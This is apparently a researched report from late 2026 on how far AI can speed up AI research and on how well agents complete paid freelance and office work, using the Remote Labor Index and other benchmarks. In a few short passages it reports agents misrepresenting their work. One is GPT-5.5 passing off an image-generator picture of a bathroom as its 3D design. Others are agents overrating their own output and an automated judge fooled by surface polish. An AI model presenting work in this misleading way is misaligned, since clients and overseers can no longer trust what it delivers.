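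The same limit applies inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If both parts cost the same at first and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8-fold improvement. Another tenfold gain on the same part lowers the total only to 1.01. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already reach 50% of its theoretical speed, research can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the parts AI cannot improve.

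A short burst of faster progress could still be substantial. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up greatly before AI fully automated it. Aschenbrenner expected such a speed-up. In his slower scenario, AI engineers with blind spots speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27. Systems that automate more than 90% of research then raise the factor above 3 in 2027–28, and full automation raises it above 10 a year later. METR's estimate for Anthropic fits the first stage. The later stages depend on the last tenth of the work, which Aschenbrenner conceded might be particularly hard to automate.

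### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

Much of the research work that AI does not automate is running experiments, which requires chips. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies. A laboratory that suddenly had a million times more researchers would still have the same number of chips to test their ideas on.

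Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). At *σ* = 0, a laboratory needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra chips achieve nothing. As *σ* rises, labour replaces compute more easily. A common formula for this is

*pace of research = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ*

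Labour and compute both start at 1. The weights come from Greenblatt's rough estimate, and as *σ* approaches 1 the formula becomes the one Kwa borrowed from him. The table shows what a millionfold increase in labour would do with compute fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace of research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2× |
| 0.75 | 11× |
| 0.8 | 21× |
| 1 | 2,000× |

Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.75. His forecast therefore doesn't require chips to be easy to replace, and the speed-up is far smaller than Greenblatt's exponents would give if they held over such a large range. But if the true elasticity were 0.5, the automated researchers would only slightly more than double the pace.

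Nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to choose between these cases. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but in a paper with Cunningham and others, they describe the findings as inconclusive. The data are poor, and nobody knows whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do. If small experiments remain informative, more efficient software will let a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. But if a convincing test must use a fixed fraction of the latest model's compute, the laboratory will run short of chips however capable its researchers are.

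Aschenbrenner believes small experiments can lead to important advances. Researchers trained the original transformer on eight chips in a few days, and he calculated that the training cluster of 2027–28 could run 100,000 GPT-4-sized experiments in a year. Automated researchers could also waste less compute. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and skipping uninformative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. He recalled an intern whose supervisor kept rejecting experiments because the supervisor could already predict the results. Aschenbrenner suggested that AI systems could develop much better intuition by training on the outcomes of millions of experiments.

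His friend James Bradbury offered a counterargument he found compelling. Universities have tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, but most of the important algorithmic progress comes from perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories. If research labour were the scarce input, the academics should contribute more. Bradbury's explanation was that they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that few of them worked on large language models, and that those who did could not see the laboratories' unpublished methods. These objections to the comparison are reasonable, but they also show that adding researchers is not enough by itself.

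Research on the transformer partly supports Bradbury's side. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pre-training algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models. Automated researchers that worked only with small models might therefore miss many of the most important improvements.

In the survey of OpenAI's research staff, respondents valued their best coding agents at 40% of headcount or 30% of compute. If losing that much headcount would hurt as much as losing that much compute, the exponents in Greenblatt's formula would be about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute, which makes compute somewhat more important than he assumed. The survey covered modest losses, so we can't infer from it what a millionfold gain in labour would do.

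AI systems that do research also need chips to run. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of its compute that goes to coding agents suggests it valued their work more than the other uses of that compute. But the original share may have been tiny, and a company that raises the share from 0.1% to 10% gives up few experiments.

A direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues think this would be expensive and suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies also track how they divide their compute. They expect that compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into research teams could dampen the acceleration.

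### Was the loop self-sustaining in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of compute stopped growing. They break the feedback into three links: how much research effort improves software, how much better software raises a model's capability, and how much a more capable model adds to research effort. If the product of the three exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating. This method doesn't require knowing exactly how labour and compute combine.

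For the first link, they use the ratio of 1 described above. For the second, Epoch AI's data imply that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. There is almost no direct evidence on the third, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. With a ratio of 1, research effort has to double every time software efficiency doubles. A 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which works out to about 15% per point, continuously compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

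The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a nearly 12-fold gain.

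The paper concludes that feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it was probably getting stronger. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes the conclusion safer, but the conclusion also depends on the ratio being 1. If the ratio were 2, as Aschenbrenner estimated, the threshold would fall to about 8% a point, and a fourfold gain would just exceed it, though a twofold gain, at about 4% a point, would not. Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They consider the evidence for each bottleneck less than overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

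METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace nearly doubled without a matching acceleration in training compute doesn't necessarily overturn the paper's conclusion, because progress can be fast without being self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) formalizes this distinction in a model where research can speed up without crossing the threshold for self-sustaining progress, or cross it before anyone notices an acceleration. Anthropic's staff and compute were both growing, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if they stopped growing.

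We can roughly check whether METR's estimate fits their calculation by assuming that compute and software each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as in Aschenbrenner's trend, and that compute kept contributing the same amount. For total progress to become 1.9 times as fast, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it made software progress about 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. With *λ* = 0.5, that speedup requires about 4.2 times as much research effort.

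This is close to the fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues thought was exaggerated, and well below the 12-fold gain needed to reach the threshold. METR's finding makes a large effect from AI more credible, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. The answer could change if *λ* is much lower than 0.5, and an average since early 2025 could understate the feedback from the newest models.

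Zvi thinks the METR result, naively extrapolated, suggests that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, whose statement ETV Bharat reproduces, says only that METR thinks the pace could accelerate further by default. If METR's tentative finding of no significant bottleneck for 12 months is right, progress could accelerate considerably more, but the finding would not establish the return on research effort that the faster forecasts need.

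### How long can compute keep growing?

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, while the world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold. The largest training runs must therefore take a growing share of the world's chips. If the largest run used 10% of them today, at these rates the largest run in five years would use 47%. Growth in training compute would have to slow to the rate at which manufacturers add capacity long before a single run could use every chip.

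More computing capacity requires chips, memory and electricity together, so a shortage of any one can hold up the others. It also requires sites, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. These figures from *The Economist*, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, do not show how much of the cancelled capacity developers built elsewhere.

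Money is another limit. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still fund much of their spending. A $50 billion annual budget that tripled each year would exceed $1.3 trillion after three years. Basil Halperin, one of the paper's authors, calls the eventual problem "running out of GDP", because AI's share of economic output cannot grow forever.

Better AI might loosen that limit by bringing in revenue or investment, which the company can spend on more chips to build a better model. This loop can contribute to a self-sustaining acceleration even if the speedup from software research alone would fade. Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their calculation because earning the money and building the data centres take longer than changing a training algorithm.

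Slower growth in compute would offset some of AI's help with research. In the earlier example, compute and software each supply half of progress. If the yearly gain from compute, measured in orders of magnitude, fell by half, overall progress would fall by a quarter. AI that doubled the pace of software progress would then produce an acceleration factor of 1.25 instead of 1.5. The factor would be lower still if new algorithms need larger training runs to show their full benefit.

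### What would factors of 3 and 10 require?

A decade of algorithmic progress in one year, as Aschenbrenner describes, would speed up AI progress as a whole by less than tenfold. On his trend, compute supplies half of the growth in effective compute, and automated researchers cannot manufacture chips ten times as fast. If software improved ten times as fast and compute grew as before, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast.

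The same arithmetic gives the software speed-up needed for any overall speed-up. Combined with the formula for partial automation, it gives the share of research work that AI must speed up, assuming compute keeps growing on trend and laboratories need the same mix of work.

| Overall acceleration factor | Software speed-up needed | Share of research AI must speed up, at 12× | Share at 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
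| 2 | 3× | 73% | 67% |
| 3 | 5× | 87% | 81% |
| 10 | 19× | Impossible | 96% |

To reach a factor of 3, AI would have to speed up most of a researcher's work. Everything it could not speed up, including the wait for experiments, could make up at most a fifth of the original time. That is well beyond the help Anthropic's staff described to METR, but AI would not have to run a laboratory alone, and people could still make some of the important decisions. A gradual decline in returns would not rule out a factor of 3. With the exponents used earlier for a ratio of 0.8, software progress would have to start at about 7 times its old pace, instead of 5, to average 3 times that pace over a year.

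The conditions for a factor of 10 are much stricter. Everything AI cannot speed up, including the wait for experiments, could take only about 5% of the time the research originally took. If experiments originally took 45% of that time, laboratories would have to get the same information almost nine times as fast on the chips they had, even if AI removed every other delay. This is close to the tenfold saving that Aschenbrenner found plausible but nobody has demonstrated. Diminishing returns would also slow progress more over such a large improvement. At a ratio of 0.8, software progress would have to start at about 34 times its old pace.

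New models also take months to train. Aschenbrenner suggested that a laboratory could either do only a handful of large runs during the year, each combining many improvements, or give up one of its 5 orders of magnitude of gains to finish a run in days. Doing only a handful of runs would leave long gaps between models, so the automated researchers could not benefit from each discovery as soon as they made it.

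Near-complete automation may also take longer than he expected. A simple model that Kwa published in February 2026, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. METR's findings at Anthropic, which came nine months later, are some reason to expect an earlier date.

Either factor would matter less for other jobs if the gains stayed within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce most economic value, and show that the narrow ones can accelerate alone. A model could become very good at making training cheaper, because a computer can measure the result, without getting any better at deciding whether to handle an auditor's query or a late payroll first. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. The gains could still spread to other jobs, because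 a system that was good only at improving algorithms might discover an algorithm that learns efficiently from a few examples and keeps learning after release. An AI accountant could then learn each subsidiary's practices on the job, as a new employee does.

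## How much paid remote work can AI agents complete today?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, together worth about $144,000, that clients had already paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a training-data company, launched it in October 2025. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reportedly scored 41.3% in November. All of the projects are self-contained, so the scores are weak evidence of how well agents would do work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues.

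### What is in the index?

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Each sample included the client's brief, the input files, the finished work, and the hours and price the freelancer reported. The team collected 550 projects this way, added about 30 from other sources, and kept 240 after several rounds of checks.

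The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large ones, some priced at over $10,000, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633, or about $22 an hour.

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, such as local photography, and work whose success the client must wait to see, such as search-engine optimisation. They also left out tutoring, which requires talking to the client, and project management, which requires working in a team. Back-end programming is missing because judges can't easily assess it in a web viewer. Brand and Burnham point out that the need for visible or audible results skews the index towards multimedia work.

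These exclusions affect the score in both directions. Agents are good at programming, so including more programming work would probably raise their scores, while including tutoring or project management might lower them. A score of 41.3% therefore would not mean that agents can do 41.3% of remote work.

Three trained judges independently compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the work passes if most of them decide a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

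The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because agents failed nearly every project in 2025. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, with a limit of 20. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

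### A ring and a bathroom

One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a pointed oval "marquise" stone in place of the rectangular one, and asked for a 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* describes how an agent handling a ring project in 2025 ignored the picture the client had supplied and submitted two AI-generated images of new rings, which did not match each other.

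Fable 5 did much better. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, its ring looks convincing at first sight, but the prongs that hold the stone have a crude, rounded shape that a professional would have fixed.

Another client supplied a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for an accurate floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model had the wrong shapes and no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work. Fable 5 produced the best floor plan and model of the three AI systems compared, but they were still not good enough to accept.

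Failures in 2025 were often basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, missing or incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and some submissions had several faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly audio, image, writing and data tasks, such as separating a singer's voice from the backing music, designing a logo, or coding an interactive chart.

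The projects that agents completed were also cheaper than average. Manus, the best agent at launch, completed six projects worth $1,720 in total. That is 2.5% of all projects but only 1.2% of the total value.

### How fast are the scores rising?

The scores up to Fable 5 come from the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and all are based on human grading. Fable 5's first score, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished. Even if the model had failed every remaining project, it would have scored 14.6%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The published score is now 15.8%.

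The 41.3% for Fable 5.2 is less certain. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, attributes it to comparisons that Anthropic published when it released the model on 9 November. But he credits his chart's data to Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, so it is unclear who ran the test and who graded the work. In the same comparisons, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, so if the figures are right, Fable 5.2 is well ahead of other strong models.

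A percentage cannot rise above 100, so it is a poor scale for measuring growth. Odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures, have no upper limit. A model that completes half the projects has odds of 1, and one that completes 90% has odds of 9.

| Model | Score published | Automation rate | Odds | Growth in odds from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 0.026 | – |
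| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.17% | 0.043 | 1.7× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.33% | 0.091 | 2.1× |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 0.188 | 2.1× |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (reported) | November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.704 | 3.7× |

The best odds doubled about every 2.7 months between October 2025 and June 2026, and at nearly the same pace, about every 2.6 months, from June to November. The jump in the last row looks like an acceleration because it covers about five months and several intermediate models.

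The same results look different on other scales. Measured in percentage points, progress seems to have accelerated rapidly, with the best score rising by 13 points in the first eight months and by more than 25 in the next five. But the score's doubling time lengthened from about 2.9 months to 3.6, which looks like a slowdown. Anyone who claims that progress on the index is speeding up or slowing down therefore needs to explain their choice of scale.

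Over the whole period, the percentage doubled about every three months, as Hinchcliffe notes, and he warns that this pace may not continue. Extending it quickly produces nonsense:

| Time after November 2026 | If the percentage keeps doubling every 3 months | If the odds keep doubling every 2.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 83% | 61% |
| 6 months | 165% | 78% |
| 12 months | 661% | 95% |

The odds give possible answers but not necessarily a good forecast, because the remaining projects may be much harder than the ones agents already complete, and a second human professional might fail to match the first on some of them. The early scores also rest on very few successes, and Opus 4.6 beat Manus by only four projects. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 1–5% for Manus and 12–21% for Fable 5. The rise to Fable 5 is much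 too large to be chance, but the exact growth rate in the early months is unreliable.

### How much of the rise came from better models?

The evaluators improved the test conditions while the models were improving. At launch, agents could spend at most $30 on each project. According to Brand and Burnham, they also had a one-hour limit and little of the software they needed. The evaluators later extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75%, too low for a competent freelancer.

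The conditions for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were even more generous. Agents could work for up to 24 hours on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and with a powerful graphics processor when needed. They ran in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, with the added ability to control the screen. The Center for AI Safety also added a separate critic agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. It found that the critic improved the results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

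The rise from 4.17% for Opus 4.6 to 8.33% for Opus 4.8 therefore reflects both a better model and a better setup. The leaderboard has no score for Opus 4.6 in the new setup, so the two effects can't be separated. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 make a better comparison because they used the same scaffold. Their test conditions differed mainly in budget, which was $50 per project for Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5. The evaluators raised the cap because Fable 5's tokens cost more and they wanted most projects to finish. Some of the extra money may have paid for more rounds of revision, but most of the near-doubling in score between these two models probably reflects greater ability.

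### Why human judges are still necessary

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that inspected the AI's work alongside the professional's and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as human judges had. They then used it to grade two models that were not part of this adjustment.

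| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track which ones are improving. But it accepted only 5% more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, whereas human judges accepted a third more.

The Center for AI Safety explains that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and view it from several sides. Agents were still weak at operating such software, so the automated judge was most easily fooled by work that looked good on the surface, which newer AI models produce more of.

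Because of this error, it matters whether humans or an automated judge graded Fable 5.2. If an automated judge with the same bias produced the 41.3% score, human judges would have accepted only about 14–18% of the projects. An automated judge is unlikely if the score came from Scale Labs, which uses human evaluators, but a model developer could have used one in its own test.

### Long projects were no harder than short ones

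METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety tested this by grouping the index's projects according to how many hours a professional had spent on them. The success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so a time horizon would describe the results poorly.

This seems to be because the time a job takes a person reflects different things in different trades. A skilled musician can transcribe a short recording quickly, but agents could not do it reliably. They also struggled to test a video game while playing it in real time. However, they took only minutes to finish some digital art and code that would have taken a person hours. Brand and Burnham looked at the public projects and concluded that freelancers spend many of their hours on fiddly details. For example, one freelancer took 60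 hours to animate a set of earbuds, though no single step required especially deep thought.

Anthropic's Economic Index report, a study of how people use Claude, found that Claude's success rate fell as the time a person would need for a task went up, as METR would predict. The two findings are compatible because longer tasks within one kind of work, such as programming, usually have more steps that can go wrong, while in a mixed collection the kind of work can matter more than the length. METR's trend is therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects agents will be able to complete next.

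### How agents perform on other kinds of office work

GDPval, from OpenAI, and APEX-Agents, from the recruitment company Mercor, cover more of the work people associate with an office. Brand and Burnham compared both with the Remote Labor Index in February 2026.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real freelance projects | 480 tasks devised by professionals | 1,320 tasks devised by professionals |
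| Kind of work | Mostly multimedia | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI model checks the answer against a list of facts | Experts compare AI and human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

In a typical GDPval task, the agent must prepare a price quote for a medical-equipment manufacturer's customer, using a price spreadsheet and international standards that it must find online. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's on 60% of the tasks and rated the two equal on another 14%, which gives the score of 74%. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

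The tasks in APEX-Agents are shorter but messier. In one, the agent must decide whether a data breach exposed personal information under European law. The relevant documents are in a folder that also contains files about another client and about privacy laws elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 30%. Using an AI grader is less of a problem here than on the ring project, because it only has to check whether an answer contains particular facts. However, Mercor used AI models to help make the tasks harder, so they may be more difficult than a banker's or lawyer's normal work.

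These scores predate the models released since February, which would probably do better. More recent results come from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with results that a grader can check. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%. The next five systems pass between 41% and 43.4%, so only about six tasks separate first place from sixth. Gemini's average score is 77.4%, much higher than its pass rate, which suggests that it often gets most of a task right but not all of it.

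Operating ordinary software is a separate skill, which benchmarks such as OSWorld test by setting agents open-ended tasks on a real computer. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* calls the company's model the best in the world at using a computer, citing examples such as filling in forms and updating customer records. Even if that claim is true, it is only partial evidence that the model can complete paid projects. When Mazeika and colleagues launched the index, they found a "stark gap" between agents' progress on computer-use tests and their results on real freelance work.

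Brand and Burnham think that if agents scored nearly 100% on all of these benchmarks, office work would change much as programming already has. People would spend less time producing documents and designs, and more time planning, handing out tasks and checking the results. Brand and Burnham do not think such scores would show that AI could replace whole professions, partly because the benchmark tasks don't require knowledge of a company's policies or strategy.

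A small test by Epoch AI supports their caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of its employees. One research organisation is hardly typical of all employers, but unlike an outside judge with 20 minutes, it knows what its work requires.

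### What does an accepted project cost?

An agent that charges $50 to attempt a $200 project can still cost more than $200 per accepted project if it fails often. If Opus 4.8 used its full $50 budget on every project and succeeded on 8.33% of them, each accepted project would cost $50 / 0.0833 = $600. Someone would also have to check every submission.

Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. Let *a* be the cost of the attempt, *k* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance of success, and *H* the freelancer's price. On average the client pays

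*a + k + (1 − p) × H*

Trying the agent first saves money exactly when the freelance price, *H*, is higher than *(a + k) / p*, the full cost of each accepted project.

The table assumes that each agent spends its whole budget and that checking takes an hour at $22, the average freelance rate in the index. The budget for Fable 5.2 is a guess based on Fable 5's.

| Model | Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per accepted project, before checking | Cost per accepted project, with checking |
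|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.25% | $800 | $1,152 |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.33% | $600 | $864 |
| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $949 | $1,089 |
| Fable 5.2 (reported score) | $150 | 41.3% | $363 | $416 |

Only Fable 5.2 would cost less than the average human price of $633, and none of the four would cost less than the median price of $200. These cost estimates are probably too high, because many attempts finish below the cap. If Fable 5 spent an average of $75, its cost per accepted project would fall from $1,089 to $614, just under the human average. The hour allowed for checking could be too short, because a real client would not have a professional's finished version to compare with, as the official judges did.

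If agents reliably succeed at logos and fail at floor plans, a client can avoid most wasted attempts by sending them only the logos. The benchmark's measure of savings, which Mazeika and colleagues call "autoflation", counts the money saved on each project that an agent completes for less than the human price, and leaves out the cost of failures. A client could achieve those savings only by knowing in advance which projects the agent would get right.

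The price of tokens is falling. With Fable 5.1, a million tokens cost $10 for input, which the model reads, and $50 for output, which it writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at $8 and $40. A $150 budget spent entirely on output would now buy 3.75 million tokens instead of 3 million. Customers can also pay double for a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

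Cheaper tokens do not always make finished work cheaper, since using 25% more tokens cancels out a 20% price cut. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of nine test suites. Each task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 on average. O'Shei concludes that companies should send work to a model like this only when cheaper models fail.

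In programming, a stronger model can also reduce costs. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested models on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts (92%) for $75 in total, or $1.29 per success. It matched Claude Opus 5's accuracy at a lower cost. However, the typical attempt lasted only 5.4 minutes, and few failed attempts added to the cost.

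As attempts get cheaper, checking becomes a larger part of the cost. If an agent with a 41.3% success rate cost only $25 per attempt, an accepted project would cost about $114, well below the median human price. Nearly half of the $114 would pay the person who checks the work.

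## What separates finishing tasks from holding a job, and could the gap close suddenly?

A client can check a single project before paying for it, but an employer cannot check everything an accountant does, and relies on her to be accurate, notice her own mistakes and learn how the company works. She also has to use ordinary software, make sense of vague requests and deal with colleagues. A digital worker would need to do all of this. Agents have become more reliable and better at using software, but they still learn little from experience, and hardly anyone has measured how well they work with people.

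### How reliable is an agent with a 16-hour horizon?

Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours describes tasks that it fails half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) offers a simple way to convert such a figure to higher success rates. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Success then falls with task length in the way that radioactive material decays, and the 50% horizon *h* is a half-life:

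*chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)*

An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the horizon for a higher success rate *p*, multiply the half-life by ln *p* / ln 0.5. A 16-hour half-life gives a horizon of about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten, so at 99.9% it is less than a minute and a half.

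METR estimated that the AI companies' best internal models had 80% horizons of three to four hours in early 2026, somewhat below the predicted five. For Mythos Preview alone, the shortfall could be noise, since the prediction would fall to 2.7 hours if the model's true half-life were 8.5 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval. But other agents also fail short tasks more often than the half-life model predicts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while constant risk implies a factor of about three.

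In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for how the risk changes. A value of 1 means constant risk, and a lower value means the risk falls as the task goes on. The models' values clustered around 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

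The table compares constant risk with two curves drawn through the measured figures of 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%.

| Success rate | Constant risk | Weibull curve | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 59 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

The two curves agree where there are data but differ by a factor of two at 99%. When fitted to all of METR's results, they differ twentyfold, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

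### Do agents get more or less likely to fail as they go?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the measured curve cannot show that risk falls during a task. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of an office's tasks and 200 hours on the other half. It would complete 79% of three-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, which almost exactly matches the measured pattern. The average risk seems to fall only because the agent tends to fail the harder tasks early.

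Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two explanations. If risk is constant within each task, and long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones, an agent should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task about as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, Zhao found that two successes in a row were more common than one success on a task twice as long, which suggests that risk rises during a task. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people or estimated how long they would take.

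AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding for this single-author preprint. It also leaves open the possibility that, as tasks get longer, their difficulty increases faster for agents than for people. However, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion to the preprint. It found that the risk of failure accelerated over long runs, and that performance could collapse within as few as 16 steps when agents directed themselves.

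If agents fail mainly on certain kinds of task, an employer can give those tasks to people and let the agents do the rest unsupervised. But if small errors accumulate as agents work, the employer has to check their work periodically, even on tasks that suit them.

High reliability may also arrive unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A small gain in ability could therefore lift a 99% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, after which progress would be harder. If the horizon instead doubled steadily every four months, it would reach eight hours in about 20 months starting from the 14-minute estimate, or 32 months starting from the 1.8-minute one.

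Few employees meet a 99% standard on unfamiliar work. METR's human testers succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting 90 minutes. An employee's reliability comes largely from knowing the job, so learning matters at least as much as avoiding random slips.

### Learning on the job

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that large companies were not using AI to transform their work mainly because models lacked continual learning (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and choose clips from his interviews, and he rated their work five out of ten. A human editor might start no better, but would notice what the audience liked and improve.

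Patel compared writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Models do learn within a session. After he rewrote a few of a model's paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned about his taste. He guessed that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, automation would have eliminated less than a quarter of white-collar jobs.

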